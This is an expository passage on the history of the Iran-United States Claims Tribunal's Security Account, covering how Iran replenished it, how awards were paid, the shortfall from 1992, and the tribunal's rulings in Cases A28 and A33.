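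By the end of September 1990 the account had fallen below $500 million 34 times, and Bush reported that Iran had replenished it each time from the interest account. These transfers totaled $832.9 million and averaged about $24 million each. Iran had also replenished the account twice when it did not have to. For most of the 1980s, then, Iran could meet its duty to replenish the account with money already in the Netherlands.

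The balance fell below the minimum in June 1990 and stayed there for about 18 months. According to Bush (1991), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the National Emergency*, the balance was only $252.8 million on 31 March 1991, and the interest account held $14.3 million. The well-known shortfall that began in November 1992 was therefore at least the second long one.

The presidents' reports give a running total for the interest transfers but not for other deposits. Everything the account had paid, plus its balance at the time, must equal the original $1 billion plus all later deposits. Subtracting the $1 billion and the interest transfers from that sum gives the total of the other deposits. The table does this for four dates, using the reports already mentioned and, for the last date, Bush (1992), *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the National Emergency*.

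| Date (amounts in $ millions) | Paid to claimants so far | Balance | Moved from interest so far | Other money added so far (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1990 | 2,004.2 | 272.0 | 832.9 | 443.3 |
| 31 March 1991 | 2,023.5 | 252.8 | 832.9 | 443.5 |
| 31 March 1992 | 2,045.3 | 500.3 | 859.5 | 686.1 |
| 30 September 1992 | 2,046.1 | 499.5 | 859.5 | 686.1 |

The method seems sound because between the last two dates, when the account received no deposits, total payments rose by the same amount as the balance fell, to the cent. By September 1992, about 56% of the $1,546 million in refills had come from interest and 44% from other sources.

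Much of the other money reached the account through deals with the United States. In September 1990 the American government moved $200 million into the account from a US-held trust fund that contained Iran's money for arms purchases. In return, Iran agreed not to demand the fund's full balance before the tribunal had ruled on its claims.

Oil brought in a similar amount. The United States had an embargo on Iranian goods, but in March 1991 it began to license individual imports of Iranian oil if the sale settled a claim before the tribunal or all the proceeds went into the Security Account. Over the following year, the other money in the account grew by about $243 million. This included the $18 million settlement payment, which brought the account back to $500 million on 3 December 1991. Presumably almost all of the remaining $225 million or so came from oil.

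That leaves about $243 million that arrived before the trust fund transfer. Bush gave no source for it, but it may have come from Iran's two voluntary replenishments. If so, it is the only large sum that Iran is likely to have paid in without an American concession or licence.

Interest could no longer cover refills of the Security Account as it had in the 1980s, partly because rates had fallen. Account C grew by $9.1 million in the six months to March 1991, when Account B held about $260 million. It grew by slightly less in the six months to September 1992, although Account B held nearly twice as much. At that pace it would have earned about $18 million a year, less than the average refill of the 1980s.

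President Clinton (1994) reported in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* that Iran made its last oil deposit on 8 October 1992 and that the final total of interest transfers was $874.5 million. Iran had therefore moved another $15 million since the end of September, nearly emptying Account C, which had held $17.3 million at that point. Four weeks later, large awards cut Account B to $253.6 million.

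## Paying awards out of the account

The large awards of November 1992 were paid the same way as the first small ones a decade earlier. When the tribunal decides that Iran owes money, its president notifies the Central Bank of Algeria, which instructs the Settlement Bank to pay. The money goes to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and then to the claimant. Iran can fight the case or settle it, but once the tribunal has made an award, none of the later steps requires Iran's consent.

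### The Esso award

A group of Esso oil companies went through this procedure in 1983. On 14 December 1981 they had filed three claims against Bank Markazi, the Iranian government and Towlid Rowghan, an Iranian refining company in which they held shares. The Iranian side filed defences and counterclaims. On 29 April 1983 the two sides agreed on a payment of $5.4 million and asked the tribunal that day to record their settlement as an award. The tribunal issued its *Award on Agreed Terms* (1983) on 5 May.

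The award ordered the Iranian respondents to pay and directed that the money come out of the Security Account. The panel then submitted it to the tribunal's president "for notification to the Escrow Agent". All three of the tribunal's panels notify the agent, an Algerian bank, through the president, so the bank has to recognise notices from only one person. This also makes the president the only tribunal official who could hold up a payment after an award.

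Besides giving up their lawsuits, the Esso companies transferred their shares in Towlid Rowghan to the Iranian government. A licensing agreement for lubricating oils also ended, and both sides dropped their claims for legal costs. All of this took effect automatically when the companies received the money, so neither side had to hand over money or shares first and trust the other to follow. The parties also asked in the settlement agreement that it be kept confidential, but the tribunal attached a copy to the award.

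| Step | Who acts | Iran's part |
|---|---|---|
| Contested award | A majority of the panel or of the full tribunal | Its appointees can vote against |
| Settlement | The claimant and the Iranian respondents | Must agree |
| Notice to the escrow agent | The tribunal's president | None |
| Instruction to pay | Central Bank of Algeria | None |
| Transfer to New York | Settlement Bank | None |
| Payment to the claimant | Federal Reserve Bank of New York | None |

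Almost all the waiting came before the award. The Esso claims took 16 months to settle, and the tribunal then took six days to record the settlement. The award sets no deadline for the president or the banks to act, but they seem to have been quick. In Case A28, Iran told the tribunal that the account had "fully and immediately" paid every award, before and after November 1992. Iran had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing that the account worked well enough without new deposits. But the United States, which was suing Iran over the account, had good reason to mention any late payment, and it argued instead that Iran also owed the remaining claimants security for future awards.

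### What the US government deducted

On 7 June 1982 the U.S. Treasury ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the last stop before the claimants, to deduct 2% from every award to repay the government for what it spent on behalf of Americans with claims against Iran. At that rate, the deduction from the Esso award would have been $108,000.

The Sperry Corporation, which had leased computer systems to Iran, challenged its deduction in court. It had filed its claim with the tribunal in January 1982 and settled with Iran for $2.8 million a month later. On 1 May 1985 the U.S. Claims Court ruled that the Treasury had no authority to impose the charge. Congress promptly passed a law authorising one, at 1.5% of the first $5 million of an award and 1% of anything above that, and backdated it to June 1982. Sperry's charge fell from $56,000 to $42,000, the amount the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.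 The new rates come to $79,000 on the Esso award.

Sperry sued again, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation. A federal appeals court agreed in 1988, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *United States v. Sperry Corp.* (1989). The justices treated the deduction as a user fee, a charge for a government service. Such a fee must fairly approximate the cost of the service, but the government need not work out the cost of each case. Sperry objected that it had negotiated its own settlement and had hardly used the tribunal. The Court answered that Sperry had filed a claim and obtained a formal award, and that the government could charge for making the tribunal available, even to someone who never used it.

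The government had made a stronger argument in its reply brief, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America, Appellant v. Sperry Corporation*. It said that $42,000 was small compared with the cost of chasing Iranian assets abroad, which the Security Account had saved Sperry. It also pointed out that Sperry had notice of the charge, because the Treasury announced it a month before Sperry and Iran submitted their settlement.

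Only claimants who won had to pay. A company that lost after years of argument owed nothing, although it had probably used far more of the tribunal's time than Sperry had. The Court found this rational, and charging only winners was also practical because the New York bank already held their money. The fee raised useful but modest sums for the government. At 1.5%, it took $60 million of awards to cover one year of the American half of the Settlement Bank's fee, before any of the tribunal's own costs.

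### Which settlements the account may pay

Sperry and the Esso companies both settled privately. The four banks had signed the Technical Agreement in August 1981 without deciding whether the account could pay settlements. Paragraph 7 reserves the money for claims under the Claims Settlement Declaration, but a private settlement might cover something else, and neither party would have reason to object because both want the money released.

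Suppose that in early 1982 Iran had wanted to buy $50 million of machinery from an American company that also had a small claim against it. The two could have added the price of the machinery to the settlement of that claim and asked the tribunal to record the total. At the time, the account held close to $1 billion, and Iran did not have to replace the first $500 million paid out. Iran would have bought the machinery with money it had pledged to other claimants.

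The tribunal dealt with this problem in May 1982, in its first ruling in Case A1. Article 34 of its rules lets the parties to a case ask it to record their settlement as an award on agreed terms. According to the case note *ITT Industries, Inc. v. The Islamic Republic of Iran* (1983), the tribunal decided that it may examine its own jurisdiction as far as it thinks necessary before approving a settlement, but will not ask whether the amount is reasonable. It can also refuse to record a settlement that does not seem appropriate within the framework of the Accords. The law report *Iran-United States (Case A/1)* (1985) describes considering jurisdiction as the tribunal's duty, so the tribunal must always do it, though it can choose how closely to look.

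This division makes sense. Iran and the claimant can judge what a claim is worth, and the money comes from Iran either way. But neither speaks for the other claimants who depend on the account, so the tribunal has to check that the claim qualifies for payment from it.

Selby and Stewart (1984), two State Department lawyers, described how the tribunal applied the rule in its early years in *Practical Aspects of Arbitrating Claims Before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. The tribunal asked for some evidence that the claimant was American, though less than it would have in a contested case. A settlement could include a general release of all claims between the parties, even those outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, as long as the account did not pay for those. Any goods Iran received under a settlement had to be part of the original claim, and Iran had to pay for new purchases with money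 from outside the account.

Iran also could not use a settlement to get money back from the account. If a claimant was owed $3 million but owed Iran $500,000 in tax, the two sides had to subtract the tax and request $2.5 million. They could not have the account pay the full $3 million and then have the claimant send $500,000 to Iran.

Some settlements depended on later events, such as a delivery or a series of partial payments. Selby and Stewart advised parties to specify what would happen if the settlement fell through, including how any money would return to the account, and to ask the tribunal to keep the claim open in the meantime. Several parties added their own escrow agent so that both sides would perform simultaneously.

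Getting Iran's consent could be slow. In Sperry's case, Iran took until July 1982 to give final approval to a settlement reached in February. Selby and Stewart wrote that the Iranian agency in the dispute usually wanted to settle, while other parts of the government delayed or opposed settlement. The tribunal sometimes wanted proof that the person signing had authority. One panel asked in several cases whether Iran's agent, its official representative at the tribunal, could act for Bank Markazi or the national oil company. These questions delayed some settlements, but by the spring of 1984 the tribunal had not rejected any on that ground.

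Iran tended to settle when it could get something besides the end of a lawsuit, such as clean title to shares it had expropriated (as in the Esso case) or equipment and training from the claimant. Selby and Stewart also reported that, in a few cases, Iranian respondents had apparently learned from Iranian arbitrators or staff that a ruling against them was coming and offered to settle before it was issued.

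George Aldrich, an American arbitrator, suspected that the settlement with ITT Industries was made partly to avoid a bad precedent. He published his opinion on the legal questions anyway so that the public could read it. Neither Aldrich nor the two lawyers were neutral. A respondent may also settle, as most lawyers would advise, because it sees that it is losing.

### The lump sum for small claims

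The United States hoped to settle the small claims, by far the largest group, for a single payment, as it had done with many other governments since the Second World War, but Iran refused to negotiate one. In December 1983 the full tribunal began preparing to decide the claims through test cases instead.

Iran agreed to the $105 million lump sum on 13 May 1990, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award on Agreed Terms* (1990) recorded it the following month. The money went to the United States rather than to the individual claimants because the government had taken over their claims. Selby and Stewart had expected that after such a deal the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, an American body, would decide what each claimant received.

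The agreement went beyond what a private claimant could have obtained. It covered some claims that were not before the tribunal, which might have been grounds for refusing it under the 1982 ruling. The tribunal wrote that an award can decide only pending claims, but that the two governments were free to settle other matters in the same agreement. By asking for the award together, they gave up any objection to paying for those matters from the Security Account.

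The reasoning works because the limits on the account come from a treaty between the two governments, and both had agreed to relax them. It is less reassuring for private claimants whose cases were still open, because they had no vote on the agreement. Money spent on claims outside the tribunal left less in the account for them until Iran replaced it.

The two governments also controlled when the money moved. Their original agreement barred the president from notifying the Algerian bank before 15 July 1990. On 19 June they asked the tribunal to issue the award at once but to send the payment notice on 15 September or the next business day. The tribunal issued the award on 22 June. Since 15 September was a Saturday, the notice was due on Monday 17 September, 87 days after the award.

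The award gives no reason for the wait, but the account was running low that summer. Without the $200 million transfer from Iran's arms trust fund in September, it would have finished that month with about $72 million. The governments may well have postponed the payment until the new money was ready.

In this case Iran did have a say in when a payment was made, but only because the United States agreed. The delay also shows how little discretion the president had, since the governments fixed the date and the tribunal wrote it into the award.

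### How much the account paid, and how long claimants waited

Selby and Stewart give the most useful breakdown of the early payments. It covers all payments up to 1 May 1984, about two and a half years after the tribunal began accepting claims.

| Awards paid to American claimants by 1 May 1984 | Number | Total | Average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements recorded as awards | 63 | $163 million | $2.6 million |
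| Contested awards | 28 | $34 million | $1.2 million |
| All paid awards | 91 | $197 million | $2.2 million |

Iran agreed to pay 83% of the money through settlements. The account still strengthened companies' position in negotiations, because it held a billion dollars to pay them if they won, and Iran knew that it could not avoid paying by ignoring an award. Iran also had less reason to hold out in order to keep its cash, since it had already handed the money over.

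The split probably became more even later, but settlements remained important. If the account paid the whole $600 million Amoco settlement, then that settlement, the $105 million lump sum and the settlements reached by May 1984 total $868 million. That is 42% of the $2,046 million the account had paid by September 1992, without counting any other settlements after May 1984.

The account made most of its payments between May 1984 and the end of September 1990, when the total paid rose from $197 million to $2,004 million, an average of more than $23 million a month. This increase was over 70% of the $2,516 million that the account had paid by March 2001.

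The tribunal worked slowly at first. Selby and Stewart counted about 3,835 claims filed and some 300 finished by the spring of 1984. The tribunal had decided only a fifth of the finished claims, and the parties had settled or withdrawn the rest. At that pace the remaining 3,536 would have taken almost 30 years, but more than three-quarters of them were small claims, which were eventually resolved in a single award.

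All private claimants had to file between 20 October 1981 and 19 January 1982, so it is easy to work out how long they waited. The Esso companies had their award in just under 17 months. The small claimants' lump sum left the account at least eight years and eight months after filing. The companies whose large awards the account paid in November 1992 had waited more than ten and a half years. According to Iran, two private claims against it were still open when the tribunal heard Case A28 in November 1999, nearly 18 years after the filing deadline.

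These waits were much longer than the time it took to transfer the money. The escrow removed the problem of collecting from Iran, but it could not make cases easier to decide.

### Attempts to stop payments

Mahmoud Kashani, one of the Iranian arbitrators, objected to the procedure. In November 1982 a panel recorded a settlement under which the Iranian government and Bank Mellat would pay the American company NCR $250,000. In *Separate Opinion of Mahmoud M. Kashani*, Kashani (1982) agreed that the tribunal should accept the settlement but opposed ordering payment from the account.

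He objected that the award was worded as if Iran had lost a case, although the parties had settled to avoid that. He also argued that the panel had confused making an award with enforcing it, which was a job for national courts. The Claims Settlement Declaration makes awards enforceable "in the courts of any nation", and under Dutch law a winner deposited an award with the local court and asked for permission to enforce it if the other side would not pay.

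Kashani had a point about the wording. The Esso award, six months later, is worded a little more tactfully, first recording the settlement and then ordering payment as a result. His argument about enforcement is weaker. Under Paragraph 7, the account exists for "paying" claims as well as securing them, and it would have little purpose if every claimant first had to go to court. The reference to national courts makes more sense as a backup for awards that the account does not pay. In the Esso case, the Iranian respondents themselves also asked the tribunal to direct payment from the account.

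If Kashani's view had prevailed, each award would have had to go through a judge before it was paid, and Iran would have had another chance to object. The tribunal continued to order payment from the account, and the 1990 lump-sum award uses almost the same formula that he had criticised in the NCR case.

An arbitrator who disagreed more strongly could refuse to sign, as some of the Iranian members did, but this had little effect on payment. The tribunal adapted its rules from a United Nations commission's standard rules for commercial arbitration, which allow two of three arbitrators to make an award. If the third does not sign, the award must state why. The president can then notify the Algerian bank as usual.

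Resignations were potentially more disruptive, because a panel without an Iranian member might be unable to decide anything. By September 1983 the panel that had handled the Esso claims was on its third Iranian arbitrator. *The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (Seifi, 1990), a doctoral thesis by a former member of the Iranian judiciary, has a chapter on arbitrators who withdraw. It includes earlier arbitrations in which the rules did not cover the situation. Some continued without the missing member, and others stopped. At the Tribunal, Iran kept appointing replacements, so the panels could go on making awards.

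Iran also asked Dutch courts to annul some of the awards, but later dropped the cases. Those courts' authority over the tribunal was unclear, because it sat in the Netherlands but existed under an agreement between two other states. A 1983 bill was meant to clarify how far Dutch arbitration law applied. Even a successful challenge would have been little use to Iran once the account had paid. The Algerian bank paid on the president's notice without waiting for a court, and the treaties protected the account from seizure in the meantime. To recover the money, Iran would have had to pursue the claimant, most likely in the United States.

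The most serious disruption came in September 1984, when two Iranian arbitrators assaulted Nils Mangård at the tribunal. Mangård, the Swedish chairman of the panel that made the Esso award, had faced Iranian objections since early 1982 but had stayed on after rulings by the tribunal and then by the chief justice of the Dutch supreme court. The tribunal suspended its proceedings after the assault and resumed work after Iran had replaced both arbitrators.

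The suspension interrupted new awards, and companies still waiting for a hearing lost several months. It did not affect claimants whose awards the president had already sent to Algiers, since neither the Algerian nor the Dutch bank needed anything more from the panels. None of these episodes seems to have stopped the account from paying an existing award. Iran itself said in 1999 that the account had paid every award immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a blocked payment.

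The account was therefore well protected against an objection to a particular award, but much less so against a breakdown of the tribunal. Violence in the tribunal's building interrupted payments for a few months, which dissents and lawsuits had failed to do.

### Complaints about the tribunal's fairness

Iran had reasons to feel that the arrangement favored Americans. Only Iran had to deposit money, and its government could not bring claims against American companies. It had filed about 1,400, but in December 1981 the tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction over one government's direct claims against the other country's nationals. Iran withdrew the claims in 1982. Iran could still bring counterclaims, but only if the American company sued first.

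The ruling followed the text of the Claims Settlement Declaration, so Iran's complaint is really about the bargain it made in 1981 rather than bias among the people who applied it.

The choice of neutral arbitrators is a more difficult matter. The first three were two Swedes and a Frenchman, and Selby and Stewart noted that the neutral members brought experience of European legal systems. None came from a developing country or one with an Islamic legal tradition. Seifi's thesis covers their backgrounds and appointment in the same part as the relationship between developing countries and international courts. But Iran's appointees had as much say in the choice as the American ones. By 1984 the six appointees had failed to agree only once, which left the decision to the Dutch chief justice.

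The tribunal also made it easier for American companies to prove their nationality. A corporation had to show that American citizens owned at least half of it, which is almost impossible to prove directly for a company with many thousands of shareholders. One panel therefore let such companies submit their shareholders' addresses and the companies' filings on large investors. If holders of 5% or more together owned less than 40% of the voting stock, the panel would infer that most of the shareholders were American. The other panels adopted the same approach.

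An address does not prove citizenship, and the method spared claimants a burden that the Declaration had placed on them. But rejecting it would have excluded many of the largest companies that had done business in Iran, which neither government can have intended. The panels also asked for more evidence when a company appeared to have substantial foreign ownership.

By May 1984 Americans had won money in 28 contested awards, but the tribunal had also dismissed 26 American claims, 15 for lack of jurisdiction and 11 on the merits. Iran thus won nearly half of the American cases that went to a decision. The numbers are small, and they exclude the cases Iran settled, which probably included many it expected to lose. Some decisions may still have been wrong, but a tribunal strongly biased toward Americans would have been unlikely to dismiss so many of their claims.

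On the American side, the government lawyers Selby and Stewart complained that Iranian respondents often filed documents late, sometimes during or after a hearing, and that the tribunal too often accepted them. They blamed Iran's tactics for much of the delay, but thought the chairmen could have applied the rules more firmly.

Ten years later, the American arbitrator Holtzmann (1994) wrote in *Separate Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann* that his colleagues had wrongly rejected an American's expropriation claim by ignoring the tribunal's own precedents and misunderstanding basic company law. He agreed with them that the claimant had failed to prove three other claims in the same case. Despite his disagreement on the expropriation claim, the claimant received nothing from the account.

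## The duty to refill the account and the shortfall that began in 1992

On 5 November 1992 the Settlement Bank notified the other three banks in the Technical Agreement by telex that the account had fallen below its $500 million minimum. Payments of several large awards had left $253,628,936.74, a shortfall of $246,371,063.26. According to Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, the balance had dropped below the minimum almost 50 times. Iran had kept topping it up until that autumn, but this time it did not restore the minimum.

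The Tribunal later blamed the fall on "certain sizable awards" without naming them, but the published figures indicate their rough size. The account held $499.5 million at the end of September 1992 and received at least $15 million in October, so it must have paid out about $260 million in five weeks. It had paid less than $1 million in the previous six months.

In November 1992 Iran needed almost a quarter of a billion dollars to refill the Security Account. The interest account, Iran's main source of refills, was nearly empty, and Iran had no other obvious source. During the earlier shortfall, Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, had reported talks with Iran about fixing it, and oil sales and a settlement payment eventually made up the difference.

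On 19 January 1993, the American agent at the tribunal wrote to his Iranian counterpart urging "immediate steps" to restore the balance. Iran refused. On 29 September, the United States and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York filed Case A28 against Iran and its central bank, Bank Markazi. The tribunal did not hold a hearing until November 1999, and it gave its decision on 19 December 2000.

### How far the balance fell

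The account kept paying awards while the case was pending, so the gap widened. The 1992 balance below is the tribunal's figure, and the later balances come from reports to Congress: Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*; Clinton (1996); White House (1997); Clinton (1998); White House (1998); and U.S. House of Representatives (2001).

| Date (amounts in $ millions) | Security Account | Below the minimum by (calculated) | Interest account |
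|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1992 | 253.6 | 246.4 | – |
| 18 October 1994 | 203.3 | 296.7 | 20.2 |
| 1 March 1996 | 195.4 | 304.6 | 37.1 |
| 24 March 1997 | 183.8 | 316.2 | 12.1 |
| 31 March 1998 | 125.9 | 374.1 | 21.7 |
| 30 September 1998 | 107.6 | 392.4 | 26.2 |
| 31 March 2001 | 93.2 | 406.8 | 45.7 |

Iran does appear to have put some money in. Between March 1996 and March 1997 the account paid $48.9 million in awards, but its balance fell by only $11.6 million, so about $37 million must have come in. The interest account held $37.1 million at the start of that period and $12.1 million at the end. Most likely Iran transferred its full balance to the Security Account at some point in 1996, and new interest then built up. The published totals never reconcile perfectly, but in the other years after 1992 the discrepancy is only about $2 million.

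If that is right, the tribunal slightly overstated Iran's refusal to replenish the account when it called it "absolute" in Case A28. A transfer of $37 million would still have left the account about $270 million short.

### The deposit of February 1996

The other deposit is better documented. In February 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iran $131.8 million to settle several disputes between the two governments. The tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* recorded the deal. Of this, $61.8 million settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice over the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down on 3 July 1988. The other $70 million was for claims at the tribunal about frozen assets and bank accounts, and for what remained of an escrow at the Bank of England.

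Of the $70 million, $55 million went into an account that Iran could use, held in Bank Markazi's name at the New York Fed. Iran authorised the United States to put the remaining $15 million into the Security Account. The $15 million came from the leftover money at the Bank of England, the funds from two accounts once held at Philadelphia National Bank, and whatever the United States had to add to reach that total. Ten years earlier, the tribunal had ruled that money reserved for bank debts could not be used for another purpose under the Accords, but this time both governments agreed to the transfer.

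Clinton told Congress that Iran had deposited funds for the first time since October 1992. The deposit could equally be described as a US payment of a debt to Iran, part of which Iran agreed to have placed in the Security Account, where it could not spend it. The deposit covered about 5% of the shortfall. It also showed that the United States could refill the account with money it owed Iran if Iran consented. In Case A28, the United States was asking for permission to do this without Iran's consent.

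### Whether the remaining money was enough

Iran's main defence was that the account did not need more money. It said that by the November 1999 hearing only two private claims against it were left, for no more than $62 million before interest. The account had paid every award in full, and Iran did not think the last claims could realistically exhaust it. Paragraph 7 describes securing and paying claims as the account's "sole purpose", so Iran argued that a balance large enough to do this also satisfied the duty to refill the account. It added that the United States should have to prove the balance was too small if it thought so.

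The Tribunal relied on the text of Paragraph 7, which keeps the $500 million minimum in force until the Tribunal's president issues a certification, which he had not done. It wrote that a treaty's purpose can help clarify unclear words but cannot contradict clear ones. Iran had also left out one of the account's two purposes, which are to pay awards and to secure their payment. The $500 million minimum provided that security.

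Iran also relied on the end of Paragraph 7, which returns "any amount remaining" to Iran after certification. It argued that the drafters would have written "the $500 million" if they had expected the account to hold that amount until then. The United States replied that Iran was free to keep more than the minimum in the account, and that the last award might take the balance below it. The tribunal agreed with the United States that the phrase covers whatever is left, which could be more than $500 million, less than that or nothing.

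The tribunal added that nobody could have verified Iran's claim without first deciding the remaining cases. If the two claimants had won the full $62 million that Iran cited, with simple interest at 5% a year since the filing deadline in January 1982, they would have been owed about $117 million. The account held roughly $100 million at the time of the hearing. Iran could have made up the difference from the interest account, but at a higher interest rate even that might not have been enough. If the tribunal had expected the claimants to win only a fraction of what they asked, it would have found the account ample, but saying so would have meant prejudging two undecided cases. The parties also disagreed about whether an American counterclaim in Case B1, with a face value of over $500 million, counted. The tribunal held that the account had to secure it for as long as it might lead to an award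 against Iran.

Iran's argument that the balance was sufficient also grew stronger over time. Because the case took seven years, Iran could defend its 1992 decision to stop refilling the account by pointing to the much shorter list of claims that remained in 1999. Claimants were still seeking more than $1.5 billion in 1992, so Mosk concluded that the amount of pending claims could not have been Iran's reason for stopping.

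### Iran's other defences

Iran asked the tribunal to read Paragraph 7 restrictively, which means choosing the interpretation that burdens a state least. It argued that no other state in international litigation had ever had to provide such a guarantee, and that the United States had provided none. The tribunal doubted that the rule had much place in modern treaty law, and held that in any case it applies only to unclear provisions. It cited the *Wimbledon* case, in which the International Court's predecessor held that a restrictive reading must stop where it would contradict a treaty's plain terms. The tribunal also did not find Iran's obligation exceptional, because the United States had made an equally unusual promise to end all the lawsuits against Iran in its courts and lift every attachment.

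The lack of an American guarantee was a real imbalance, but Iran had accepted it in 1981 in exchange for other things. Iran's reading would also have removed the minimum-balance requirement altogether rather than narrowed it.

Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter may look beyond a treaty's text if the ordinary reading gives a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result. Iran thought it absurd to keep $500 million in the account to cover claims worth a small fraction of that. The Tribunal replied that both governments could have foreseen this in 1981, because the number of claims was bound to fall while the minimum stayed the same. It had already written in 1986 that Paragraph 7 implied a substantial balance at the end of the Tribunal's work.

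Iran also pointed to changed circumstances: lower oil prices, its long war with Iraq and the shrinking number of claims. The Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change, but Iran wanted to keep the treaty in force and perform it differently. It relied on a clause of the Claims Settlement Declaration that requires the tribunal to take changed circumstances into account. The tribunal found that the earlier cases applying this clause concerned contracts, and that the stricter Vienna rule governs treaties. It considered all three changes foreseeable. The war was already under way when Iran signed the Accords, and oil prices have never been stable.

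Iran's most unusual defence was "approximate performance". In 1956 Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote that if one party's conduct makes it impossible to apply a legal instrument literally, others should apply it as closely to its main object as they can. He was writing about South West Africa, now Namibia, where South Africa was defying international supervision. Iran argued that, given its circumstances and American misconduct, it had come as close as it could to performing Paragraph 7.

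The tribunal saw several problems with this argument. Lauterpacht had stated only his own view, and when Slovakia relied on the same idea in a dispute with Hungary over a dam project, the International Court declined in 1997 to decide whether any such principle existed. Lauterpacht had wanted to preserve an arrangement that another party was obstructing, whereas Iran was trying to excuse its own failure to perform. Nor had anything made replenishment impossible, since Iran implied that it could pay by offering to deposit more money if an award required it.

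Iran's allegations of misconduct went well beyond the account. It accused the United States of helping Iraq in the war, attacking Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, keeping trade sanctions in place, failing to return the assets of the Shah and his relatives, failing to enforce awards in Iran's favor and interfering in its internal affairs. Iran said this conduct had damaged its ability to pay. The United States denied the allegations and replied that they belonged to other cases. The tribunal did not decide whether any of them were true. It treated them as part of the approximate-performance defence, which failed because Iran could still make the deposits.

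Late in the hearing, Iran added that the whole dispute was unsuitable for a tribunal to decide and listed eight conditions it thought a claim had to meet. The tribunal answered that the two governments had created it to resolve such disagreements.

### A finding without an order

Iran therefore lost every argument about what Paragraph 7 means. The Tribunal declared that Iran had been in "non-compliance" since late 1992 and called this finding a partial satisfaction for the United States. But it refused to order Iran to pay, writing that it expected both governments to keep their commitments and that it "cannot assume that Iran will remain in non-compliance in the future".

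That assumption was generous, because Iran had refused to refill the account for eight years. At the hearing, Iran's agent committed the government only to add money "to the necessary extent for the payment of the awards" if the balance ever proved too small. Iran had not told the tribunal that it would replenish the account if it lost the case. The tribunal wrote that it appreciated the pledge and understood why Iran considered a full refill unnecessary, but that the pledge did not remedy the breach.

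Under the pledge, Iran would have paid only after an award exceeded the account's balance, whereas Paragraph 7 required it to deposit the money before anyone knew whether a claimant would win. Claimants would therefore have had to trust Iran to pay, and the account existed because claimants in 1981 had not wanted to rely on that trust.

The United States had also asked for permission to pay its own debts to Iran into the account until the balance reached $500 million. If the tribunal awarded Iran $50 million while the account held $100 million, the United States could have sent the $50 million to the Settlement Bank instead of paying Iran directly. Iran would have owned the money but could not have spent it freely before the president's certification. The United States compared this to a set-off, in which two parties subtract one debt from the other. It argued that Iran should not collect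 awards while withholding the security it owed to Americans.

Iran objected that this was enforcement, which the Accords leave to national courts. The tribunal refused to allow such payments because it could not "anticipate continued non-compliance". It did not decide whether it had the power to allow them.

Most of the nine members wrote separately. Mosk thought the stated expectation should count as an order. In August 1998 the tribunal had told the United States that it expected prompt payment of a certain sum to Iran, and the United States had paid. Mosk would still have allowed the payments into the account, because he considered this the "least drastic" remedy if Iran stayed in breach. He would also have made the ruling bind Bank Markazi as well as the government.

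Assadollah Noori, an Iranian appointee, concurred in the result because the tribunal had not ordered Iran to refill the account to $500 million, a level he called "presently unnecessary and irrational." He dissented from the finding that Iran had not complied, which he thought rested on a rigid reading of the text and ignored twenty years in which Iran had kept its promises. He wrote that only one private claim remained by then, and that the tribunal should return the balance to Iran once that claim was over.

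Members as far apart as Mosk and Noori could both sign a finding with no order attached, which may be one reason the tribunal stopped there. The drawback became clear within a few months, as the account still held only $93.2 million at the end of March 2001.

### Case A33

On 30 August 2001 the United States asked again for an order in Case A28, and on 17 September the tribunal again refused, though its finding against Iran still stood. In an opinion on the refusal, which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2021) later published online, one member wrote that nobody should be surprised, because a tribunal that had issued no order after "eight years and six weeks of non-compliance" was unlikely to issue one now. The member thought the United States had been wise to ask, since Iran might otherwise have argued that the United States had given up its right.

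The United States then brought a new claim, Case A33, asking the Tribunal to order Iran to replenish the account and to pay at least $100,000 for the wasted cost of Case A28. At the hearing in September 2003, it also asked the Tribunal to suspend Iran's remaining claims until Iran complied, evidently because it had concluded that an order alone might not be enough.

Iran argued that the tribunal had already decided the matter. It said that only the last nineteen words of the earlier decision, which denied the American requests, were binding, and that everything before them, including the finding that Iran was in breach, was merely reasoning. It also argued that the United States was in effect asking the tribunal to revise or enforce that decision, and that the tribunal could do neither.

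The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (9 September 2004) rejected this. It found that the whole operative paragraph of the earlier decision was binding, and that the Tribunal had refused to issue an order only because it expected Iran to comply. More than three years later, Iran had made no move to comply, so the reason for refusing an order no longer applied.

The tribunal also held that a continuing breach can give rise to a new claim. It relied on a dispute between Peru and Colombia over Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician who had taken refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. In November 1950 the International Court of Justice found that Colombia had granted him asylum improperly. Colombia let him stay, Peru returned to the court, and in 1951 the court held that the asylum had to end. In the same way, the United States could complain about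 every day since December 2000 that Iran had left the account short.

The resulting order was a single sentence stating that "Iran is requested to comply" with its obligation. The tribunal explained that it regularly phrases its orders to the parties as requests, and cited some twenty examples from its first few years. But it also wrote that it had now "done all that it can do" to promote compliance, because the Accords give it no power to enforce its decisions.

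The tribunal refused to suspend Iran's claims, on the ground that its job was to decide them. This was probably right legally, since no clause of the Accords makes a hearing conditional on good behavior. The refusal also removed the only form of pressure the tribunal could have applied on its own. Each government had to pay its own costs, as is normal in disputes about what the Accords mean.

The United States could in theory have asked a national court to enforce the ruling, because Paragraph 17 of the General Declaration lets the winning government enforce such decisions "in the courts of any nation". To refill the account this way, it would have had to find Iranian state property that a judge was willing to seize, which is the search the account was meant to spare Americans.

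Iran's appointees disagreed with at least part of the decision. Mohsen Aghahosseini dissented from the request to comply. In a separate opinion published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), Noori treated the 2000 decision as final and recalled that he had "vehemently dissented" from its finding against Iran.

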